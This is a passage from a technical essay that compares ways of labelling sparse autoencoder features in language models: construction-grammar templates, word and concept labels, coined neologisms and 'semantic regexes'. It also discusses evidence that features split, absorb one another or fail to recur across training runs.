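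Many constructionists now speak of entrenchment, the strength with which a pattern is fixed in memory. Goldberg defines a construction as a cluster of imperfect memory traces that resemble one another in form, function and context. Such clusters have no sharp boundaries, so this definition abandons the yes-or-no test for what counts as a construction. Defenders can fairly say that the vagueness is in the language. Dictionaries are useful even though linguists have never defined exactly what counts as a word.

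A better reply is that algorithms now apply explicit criteria, so anyone who runs Dunn's method or that of Van Eecke and Beuls on the same data with the same settings should get much the same list. Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi also report that grammars learned from different kinds of text become more similar as the amount of text increases, which suggests that the lists reflect more than chance features of a sample. Dunn has since extended the experiments to 35 languages in *Exposure and Emergence in Usage-Based Grammar* (2022).

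But the two methods use different criteria and would produce different lists from the same text. Dunn's algorithm discards patterns that don't contribute enough to justify keeping them. Van Eecke and Beuls keep everything, and 48.4% of their constructions occur only once in the corpus, so any frequency threshold above one would remove almost half. Each inventory is reproducible given its method, but the data give no reason to prefer either method.

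The critics are therefore right that English has no definite stock of constructions to check a model's features against. This is a limited problem for construction labels, because a label has to predict a feature's behaviour, and it can do that whether or not linguists agree that the pattern is a unit of English. Suppose a feature fires on "a recovery waiting to happen" but not on "an accident on the motorway" or "waiting to board". Then [N waiting to happen] describes what activates it better than "accidents" or "waiting" does. The four-cell table that Stefanowitsch and Gries use for verbs could be used to check this on a larger scale, with rows for whether the pattern is present and columns for whether the feature is active.

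## The case for word and concept labels

A label such as [N waiting to happen] is worth its extra complexity only if simpler labels predict the feature's behaviour less well. The simplest labels are words and concepts, and there is good evidence for both. Some features respond to a thing or an idea however a text expresses it, so a label that names a pattern of words would be too narrow. Many others respond to one word wherever it occurs. Construction grammar adds little to the description of these features, because it counts every word as a construction.

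### One bridge in many languages and in pictures

The best-known concept features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features, about 12 million of which fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature used in the famous chatbot demonstration comes from this dictionary. On English text, its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activated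 on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

A construction needs a linguistic form, which pictures lack. A feature's response to several languages wouldn't settle whether it represents a concept, since some grammatical features also work across languages, but a response to pictures is hard to explain if the feature represents a construction. A constructionist could reply that the feature captures only the function side of a construction. That may be true, but most people would call a meaning without a form a concept.

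Concept features can be quite abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened it while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The label "error in code" predicts all of these results, but no template of words and slots would.

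They also compared features of different kinds on a single prompt, in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to predict a word for how he feels. A feature for "be" in "want to be" and a feature for the word "alone" were among the most active. But ablation showed that two other features, one for the wish to be alone and one for sadness, did the most to make the model prefer "sad" to "happy". In this case the concepts mattered more than the wording, though this is only one example, and the researchers chose it.

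Even this dictionary lacked features for many concepts. The model could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training data were the most likely to be missing. The model may represent such a concept through several broader features, in which case the concept has no feature of its own to label.

### Concepts and propositions

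*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes or wants. Unlike a concept, a proposition can be true or false. The distinction matters because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

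Chalmers accepts that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet stand for concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, but doubts that all do. One feature is active when the model flatters the user. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so this feature may reflect a disposition rather than a concept. Another feature, for unsafe code, might stand for the proposition that the code is unsafe. Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition, and thinks it more plausible that concepts such as "Australia" and "hot" somehow combine into "Australia is hot".

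The label "unsafe code" could stand for the concept of unsafe code or for the proposition that the code at hand is unsafe. A feature for the concept should also fire on an essay about unsafe code, while a feature for the proposition should fire only when the code at hand is unsafe. Templeton and colleagues report features that fire both on code with security holes and on abstract discussion of security holes, which suggests these features represent the concept. So Chalmers's distinction limits what anyone can learn from a list of active concepts, but it is only a weak objection to using concepts as labels for single features.

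### Features that follow single tokens

A large share of features can be labeled with a word rather than a concept. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which features fired. They found that 76% of the features fired on at least one token.

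Dooms and Wilhelm also tested the features on the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. They found that most features responded to at least one of these sequences, and they describe the rest as semantically more interesting.

Their explanation is that an SAE learns to reconstruct whatever occurs most often in its training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common in the training text as an arbitrary sequence, and the last few tokens largely determine the activation even in later layers. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its error by giving common tokens their own features.

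Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 features in the dictionary by hand:

| What the feature follows | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 9 | "recipe", "told", "With" |
| A set of tokens | 5 | "weeks", "months" and "years"; "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" |
| Short sequences | 4 | the token after "sorry"; the "s" in "20s" |
| Something else or unclear | 3 | two features they could not identify |

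By this count, words or sets of related words describe 14 of the 21.

The figure of 76% doesn't mean that a word label is right for 76% of features. A feature for animals in general might fire on "dog" alone. A feature can also depend on position. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how long features stay active, lists one for the word "In" at the beginning of a sentence. A test that puts every token at the start of a text would probably activate this feature and make it look like a plain word feature.

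Labelling models often make the opposite mistake and replace a word with a concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which tests another way of generating labels, gives the example of a feature that a public database describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" but whose strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found a similar problem with features that seemed to track reasoning. For 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. Someone who wants to detect when a model is reconsidering a plan could end up detecting words such as "wait" instead. Defenders of word and concept labels can fairly say that these features need better labels of the same kind, and that constructions wouldn't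 help.

### Does the model use single-word features?

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition. It counts a feature only if one whole word, with its variants, fills at least 12 of the feature's 20 strongest activations and the strongest activation is well above the second. In SAEs from the series that Dooms and Wilhelm studied, only 364 of about 295,000 features passed, with 331 in the first layer and one in layer 8.

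The definition seems too strict for labelling. A feature that fires about equally strongly on every occurrence of "recipe" would fail, because its two strongest activations would be nearly the same. Dropping only the whole-word condition raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The share of features that a word describes well is probably far above the share Cho and colleagues counted and somewhat below 76%.

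Their main experiment tested whether such features affect the output. For this they selected features differently, choosing those whose directions closely match the model's vector for a particular word. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured how much the model's score for that word fell. As a control, they ablated other features of similar strength. Ablating the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than the control did in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

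| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Words that keep roughly their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

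An SAE family is a set of SAEs trained with the same recipe. The last column gives the share of features whose word stayed within about twice its former rank among next-token candidates, measured at the same layer. A high share suggests that other features carry the same information.

The effect of an ablation also depends on its depth. In Gemma-2-2B, ablation in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablation in the first quarter. Early ablations disturbed the layers after them more, though this must be partly because there are more of those layers.

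LlamaScope features look the most redundant, but Cho and colleagues tested that SAE family only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the cause could be the model or the SAE. The Gemma results are easier to interpret because they include two SAE families on the same model. For 627 matched pairs of features for the same word, the BatchTopK feature affected later layers more than the GemmaScope one. The same word can therefore be the right label for two features even if removing them has different effects.

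It is also unclear how the measured effect relates to how the model uses these features. A feature for "recipe" fires on "recipe", and the test measures the model's score for "recipe" as the next token. Words are seldom repeated immediately, so it would be more useful to know whether the feature helps to predict "for" or "book". Removing a direction that resembles a word's vector might also lower that word's score almost automatically. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing features with equally close matches to word vectors, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine settings. The effect therefore seems real, but the word label still describes what activates the feature much better than how the model uses it.

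### How reliably do features fit their labels?

A feature labelled "watermelon" might fire on watermelons in recipes but not on watermelons in the news. Its strongest examples wouldn't reveal the gap. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore measured how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble the ones that activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

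In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 94% fired on more than half of the new texts. Of the other 82, 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing doesn't explain the failures, because people who compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating passages found 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for further real passages.

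These results probably overstate the features' sensitivity. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. In dictionaries of a million features this removed 79% of the sample, and they acknowledge that it may favour simple features. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. The label "mathematics" then names the right concept but leaves out the exception.

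High sensitivity doesn't show that a concept is the right label, either. The new texts imitate whatever the examples have in common, including their wording, so a feature for a phrase could score as well as a feature for an idea. More worryingly for current labels, Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding an automatic description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the descriptions were too general, a fault that structured feature descriptions are meant to correct.

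### Relations between concepts

Relations between words or concepts, such as "opposite of" or "kind of", do not seem to have neat features of their own. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied word pairs that were synonyms, opposites, or a general and a specific term, such as "animal" and "dog". They trained probes to recognise the relation and ranked SAE features by their weight in a second probe. To get 90% of the effect of the top 327 features, they needed 256 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 296 in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M.

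In the Llama model, adding the chosen features to unrelated pairs raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the intended relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. When the features were ablated, the probe stopped assigning the correct relation to 24% to 62% of pairs. The effects in GPT-2 were small. Diera and Scherp measured only the probe's decisions, so they make no claim about the model's output. A probe can also spread its weight over many features when fewer would be enough, so 256 is a poor estimate of how many the model needs.

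Still, a dictionary may well have features for "hot" and "cold" and none that fits the label "opposites". Constructions wouldn't fill this gap, because Diera and Scherp put all the pairs into the same three sentence frames, such as "A and B are connected", so only the paired words differed from one relation to another.

### What words and concepts leave out

Templeton and colleagues list the five features that fire most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Three have obvious word or concept labels: the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, and famous landmarks. A fourth fires on words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate". The fifth fires on "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". The template "[Name] Bridge" captures this feature better than the word "bridge" or "bridges", neither of which is adequate, but the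 template has to cover more than one language. Claude 3 Sonnet also had features for positions in a list, whatever the items were, and neither word nor concept labels fit these.

Other researchers have also needed extra categories. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares features with brain scans and classifies the features as semantic, syntactic, lexical, predictive or other. Its example of a syntactic feature fires in "the man who came", and its example of a predictive feature fires in "In conclusion, we find". It reports about 6,700 semantic features, which is either 20% or 41% of the dictionary, depending on which of the paper's two dictionary sizes the figure refers to.

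Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used a stricter test and found a lower share of concept features. They drew 1,000 features at random from a dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model. A feature passed if at least six of ten strong examples shared a stable meaning or function that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could not explain. 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% are a mix of features for words, features for patterns and features with no clear description, so the result is little help in estimating how many features need a label other than a word or a concept.

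Only Dooms and Wilhelm have counted these groups separately, and they found that four of 21 features (19%) followed short sequences. With so few features, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%. An ordinary label might also be good enough for some of the four, such as "causality" for the one that fires on "due to".

The share also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm built a version with a separate table that supplies a standard vector for each token, so the dictionary no longer had to store the tokens. The proportion of features that any single token could activate fell below 5%. The features that replaced them included "in the [any token]", "to [any token] and", and a number followed by "feet", "meters" or "degrees". Wang and colleagues instead averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens during training, and the share of high-level concepts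 doubled to 34.8%.

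## The case for a description language built from the features themselves

People devised words, concepts and constructions to describe their own language and thought. A language model may divide text differently, so some researchers want a vocabulary based on the model. One proposal is to coin new words for machine concepts, and another is a notation for the patterns that activate features, which looks much like construction grammar.

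### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. Even a concept that both seem to share, such as positive sentiment, probably has different boundaries in a model. The paper's best example is an earlier study in which Kim and other researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. The concepts were foreign to human chess, but people could learn them.

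Hewitt and his co-authors therefore propose neologisms, or new words, at a useful level of abstraction. People would almost never need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. Similarly, they think a full account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed and a record of its outputs is too coarse.

A new word also guards against confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from the human concept. The same precaution would help with a "mathematics" feature that does not activate on algebra.

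Proponents of a new vocabulary argue that it would be useful even if existing words could be combined to describe anything, because long descriptions are awkward to use and to build on. For example, without the word "house", English would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse".

To test the idea, they added a new token to the vocabulary of a small Gemma model and trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The training data paired preferred and rejected responses to prompts that contained the new token.

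In the length experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. None of Gemma's answers to the test questions met the requested length when the prompt used "ensure", but many did when it used the new word.

In the diversity experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time, and within 40 tries more than 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A new word trained on varied responses raised that chance substantially.

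Both experiments taught a machine human concepts, length and variety, that English already names. They show that a trained token can control a small model better than a plain instruction, but they don't show that models have concepts English lacks. A third experiment went in the other direction by training a new word on the answers that Gemma itself rated highest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested with "extremely" and the new word, and 3.2 to those requested with "extremely not" and the new word. The gap is modest, and the new word still seems to mean something close to "good".

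### Can English do the same job?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues come closer to testing whether new words are necessary. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, in a newer Gemma model. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

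Next they asked the model what each new word meant. A second model condensed the replies into an English instruction, which replaced the new word in the prompt. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single English synonym closed only 39%. A few sentences of English therefore did almost as well as the new words, which supports the objection that existing language is enough. However, the test favoured English, because the researchers had used English to specify the concepts.

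Gemma listed "lack" among the synonyms for its "single-sentence answer" word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. If one language model writes a feature's label and another scores it, a word like this could score highly and still mislead human readers.

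Neither paper coins words for the entries of an SAE dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* inserts an SAE feature's direction into a model and trains the model's later layers to explain it, but the explanations are in ordinary English. A dictionary of a hundred thousand new words would be very hard to learn, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that an exhaustive map of features would bring much understanding. Neologisms look more promising for naming a few important concepts than for labelling features in general.

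### A notation for what activates a feature

A more practical option is to keep familiar words but restrict how labels combine them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with a notation modelled on regular expressions, or regexes, the patterns programmers use to search text. An ordinary regex can find any four digits in a row, but unlike a semantic regex, it can't find words by their meaning, such as the name of any colour or flower.

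The notation has three basic units, called primitives, and several ways to modify or combine them:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | members of a category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
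| Sequence | `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` | "colored yellow" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

A vertical bar marks alternatives. The regex `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches both "black and white" and "green or yellow".

Boggust and colleagues derived these components by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a public database that covers many models and layers. They added a component when it captured a recurring pattern, let them describe more features, and kept the notation readable. They stopped once they could describe every feature they had examined.

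The labelling model's prompt contains a short definition of the notation, four worked examples and the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted.

### How semantic regexes compare with English labels

Boggust and colleagues tested the notation on GPT-2 small and on two sets of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. They sampled 100 features from every layer and used GPT-4o-mini to write and score the labels. They compared the regexes with two standard methods of producing English labels. Max-acts gives the labelling model 20 passages with the active tokens highlighted. Token-act-pair, the older OpenAI procedure, gives it five passages as lists of tokens and their activation strengths.

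The mean scores for GPT-2 small were:

| Measure | Question it asks | Semantic regex | max-acts | token-act-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do new texts written from the label activate the feature? | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | Does the label separate activating passages from random ones? | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | Does it pick out the right tokens in a passage? | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
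| Responsiveness | Do activating passages match the label more often than random ones? | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Purity | Are the passages that match mostly activating ones? | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness | Does it fit what the model writes when the feature is strengthened? | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes perform on a par with natural language, which is fair for clarity but generous overall. Across the three sets of dictionaries, the regexes had a lower mean than the natural-language method max-acts in 17 of 18 comparisons, with shortfalls of 12 to 19 points on purity and 11 to 15 on faithfulness. A statistical test that tolerated a 5% shortfall supported equality in only five of the 18. The regexes were mostly level with or ahead of token-act-pair, another natural-language method.

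The notation may not explain the whole gap, since the max-acts prompt contains twice as many passages. The models could also use English well but had only a brief introduction to semantic regexes. Repeating the test on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o, a stronger model, produced much the same differences. At most, one can conclude that a very restricted notation loses surprisingly little accuracy.

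In return, the regex labels are shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. For one feature, the regex is `[:symbol 54:]`, while an English label is a long description of how the feature responds to the sequence 54 as a year, a time or some other number.

The regexes are also more consistent than English labels. Boggust and colleagues labelled the same GPT-2 features five times each, using a different sample of activating passages each time. The regexes were identical in 33.6% of comparisons, against 12.2% for the English labels from token-act-pair and 0% for those from max-acts. English labels can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so these figures overstate how unstable they are. Identical strings are still useful, because a program can use them to find duplicate features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers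 fire on "Advertisement", and both have the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, but their English labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

Counting the components of a regex gives a rough measure of a feature's complexity. In samples of 1,000 features per layer, features in later layers needed regexes with more components. Lexemes and single-primitive labels became rarer, while fields, sequences and alternatives became more common. This agrees with earlier findings that later layers represent more abstract things. But a muddled feature also needs a long list of alternatives, so part of the increase could come from muddled features rather than abstract ones.

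In the last test, 24 AI experts at Apple each read labels for six features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the gap in activation between the best of the three phrases and the near miss. On nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the regex as with the max-acts label. Boggust and colleagues had picked features for which both labels were accurate, so the study measured how well people understand accurate labels and did not measure how common such labels are.

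The regex `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` led every participant to include "p.m.", while one reader of the English label took it to mean any time in the evening. The English label worked better for a feature that responds to days of the week inside full sentences. Readers of the regex `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

### Translating the regexes into constructions

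A semantic regex has fixed words and open positions, and each position restricts its fillers. Construction templates have the same ingredients, so translation is easy:

| Semantic regex | Construction template | Meaning a constructionist would add |
|---|---|---|
| `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` | [X expects to Y]; [X is expected to Y] | X foresees doing Y; others foresee that X will do Y |
| `[:field number:][:symbol times the:][:field amount:]` | [number] times the [quantity] | one quantity is a multiple of another |
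| `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | [title] [surname] | refers to a politician by office, fairly formally |

Moving from symbol to lexeme to field also increases schematicity, from one fixed string to an open slot. *Dancing with Deer* gives meaning its own column when it lists constructions, but the regexes have no such column. In its example "pushed at the buttons", the word "at" marks an attempt to apply force. A regex could list the verb and "at", but it could not record that meaning.

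In the "expect" case, the missing column would distinguish two uses. "He expects to finish on time" is about his own plans, while "it is expected to rain" reports a forecast by unnamed people. A constructionist would probably list two constructions where the regex has one pattern. If the feature fires equally on both, the regex more accurately describes what activates it.

The "times the" regex has the opposite problem, because it includes something that can't activate the feature. It comes from a worked example in the labelling prompt, where the feature is active on "the" in the passage "about three times the rate seen in Hawaii". GPT-2 and Gemma process text from left to right, so the activation on "the" can't depend on the later word "rate". The regex's final slot may describe what the model predicts will come next. That would make it part of the function, although the notation has only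 one place for both form and function.

A description can also use context in place of a restriction on a slot. In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "covered the story" and "covering the famine" as the lexeme "cover" in the context of journalism. A constructionist would instead restrict the object, describing the pattern as people covering an event or an issue. The two descriptions differ on whether the feature should fire on "the reporter covered the typewriter with a sheet", which is about a journalist but not about reporting.

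### Patterns that neither notation handles well

Surveys of features also reveal conditions that linguists rarely write into a template. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied features in GPT-2 small's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. They derived rules for these features from the model's weights instead of guessing them from example texts.

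Some of their rules are close to constructions. One first-layer feature responds to "if", then any stretch of text, then "then". This is easy to write in construction grammar as "if [clause], then [clause]", but the semantic regex notation has no component for a gap of arbitrary length. It also has no wildcard, which makes it hard to describe the "in the [any token]" features that Dooms and Wilhelm found.

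Other rules depend on something being absent. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but much less if "twitter" has appeared in the text. Friedman and colleagues found rules of this kind for more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. Adding the suppressing word to a text lowered activation, and each repetition lowered it further. Example-based labels tend to miss such rules because the strongest examples don't contain the suppressing word. A few features also depended on counts, such as one that fired more strongly after several uses of "games".

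These rules are good evidence that a vocabulary for features needs parts that linguists would not have supplied, but they don't yet make good labels. Most features needed about 100 "if … then" rules for a good description, which is too many for a readable label. Slots might shorten the list, since one rule for "[Canadian city] … speaks" can replace a separate rule for each city.

### Do semantic regexes make constructions unnecessary?

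Boggust and colleagues started from features and arrived at a description language with fixed parts, restricted slots and a single notation for everything from a word ending to a phrase. This gives some support to the case for constructions, but the derivation was not fully independent. They took the terms "lexeme" and "field" from linguistics, and ordinary regexes already have fixed and open parts. Almost any notation for recurring patterns in text would need both.

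In learned construction grammars, such as the one in *Exploring the Constructicon* (2023), a slot can require a part of speech. Semantic regexes have no component for this, and the omission may be more informative than the components they include. If a survey of thousands of features really found no need for "any noun" or "any verb", then patterns as schematic as the ditransitive may seldom have a feature of their own. The survey can't establish this, because it relied on activating examples, and a feature for verbs in general would look like a semantic field if its strongest examples all involved giving.

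A sceptic about constructions can argue more simply that semantic regexes already describe the form side, that researchers have tested them on real features, and that a construction template adds only a meaning. Adding the meaning is worthwhile if it predicts something the form doesn't, such as the feature's effect on the output. The regexes' low faithfulness scores suggest that they leave much of that effect undescribed, though English labels written from the same kind of passages score only somewhat better.

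The human study suggests how to add meanings to feature descriptions. The English label for the "expected to" feature said that the phrase often signals a prediction about the future, which is roughly what a constructionist would write as its function. One participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means, since it makes no prediction. The sentence activated the feature strongly. The remark about function was reasonable, but it misled the participant about what activates the feature. Recording a feature's function and what activates it in separate fields, as constructicons do with function and form, would avoid this mistake.

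So semantic regexes weaken the case for using construction templates to describe form, but they don't settle the more distinctive claim that features pair a form with a function.

### Where semantic regexes fail

Short labels can be too broad. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. A reader would expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too, but it doesn't fire strongly there. They suggest subcategories such as `musician.name`. Linguists have the same problem when they describe what can fill a slot. *Constraining constructions with WordNet* (2025) describes how the Italian constructicon restricts fillers with topics from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. With shared categories of this kind, readers would have to guess less about what a field covers.

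The notation also allows several labels for one pattern. `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` is valid, but the context adds nothing. The notation doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes "Fruit" with a capital, and the labelling model is inconsistent about this. A style guide and a few extra symbols could fix most of these problems.

Features with mixed meanings are much harder to describe, and no choice of vocabulary can give them a simple name. A regex can list two unrelated things, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but for a more tangled feature the labelling model produced a long string of alternatives that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. Boggust and colleagues say that their notation doesn't solve this problem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces the mixing to researchers training and judging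 SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, but not on whether each feature corresponds to one concept. SAEs that are optimal on the first two measures routinely mix several concepts in one feature.

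## The case that single features are not stable enough to name

Even a feature with one clear meaning may not reappear when someone trains a second dictionary on the same model. Its label, whether a word, a concept, a regex or a construction, would then describe one training run rather than the model.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that a definitive list of features would have to be complete and unique, with no equally good alternative. Its units would also have to be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller ones. They call such units canonical and doubt that SAEs find them.

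### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and the choice affects what the features are. In an early Anthropic study, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one for its letters, one for its digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text. After this change, known as feature splitting, the label "base64" no longer described any single feature.

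In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which stops firing on "lion" when another feature covers that token.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation on "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the initial L and one for everything else about lions. Two features, each at strength 1, add 2 to the penalty. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation at strength √2 and adds only about 1.41. Training therefore tends to build the initial L into the "lion" feature and leave the general initial-L feature inactive on that word, though it still fires on "lamp" and "letter".

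The same pressure can merge unrelated features. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but "blue square" is a less basic unit than "blue".

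### Taking dictionaries apart

Leask and colleagues compared real dictionaries by moving features from one to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they inserted a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, the reconstruction sometimes improved, which means the smaller dictionary had lacked the information in that feature. Sometimes it got worse, because the feature overlapped with those already in the smaller dictionary and the reconstruction included the same information twice.

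The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, predicted fairly well which would happen. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these was a feature for "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. A constructionist would list "make sure" as a unit, but whether the dictionary lists it depends on how many features the researcher chose to give it.

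Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, to see whether they break down into simpler ones. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each direction. The "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

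This is good evidence that features overlap, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. Apart from the capital E, most of the Einstein list would also fit Max Planck, so the unexplained 45% may include whatever makes the feature specific to Einstein.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose varied only the random starting weights, which, unlike dictionary size, are not a deliberate choice. They kept the dictionary size, the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They then matched the features of two runs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

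By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to label on average, but some had excellent labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The feature matched with it in the other run fired on stray characters inside longer words. A researcher who saw only the first run would have had no reason to suspect that learning the legal feature depended on chance.

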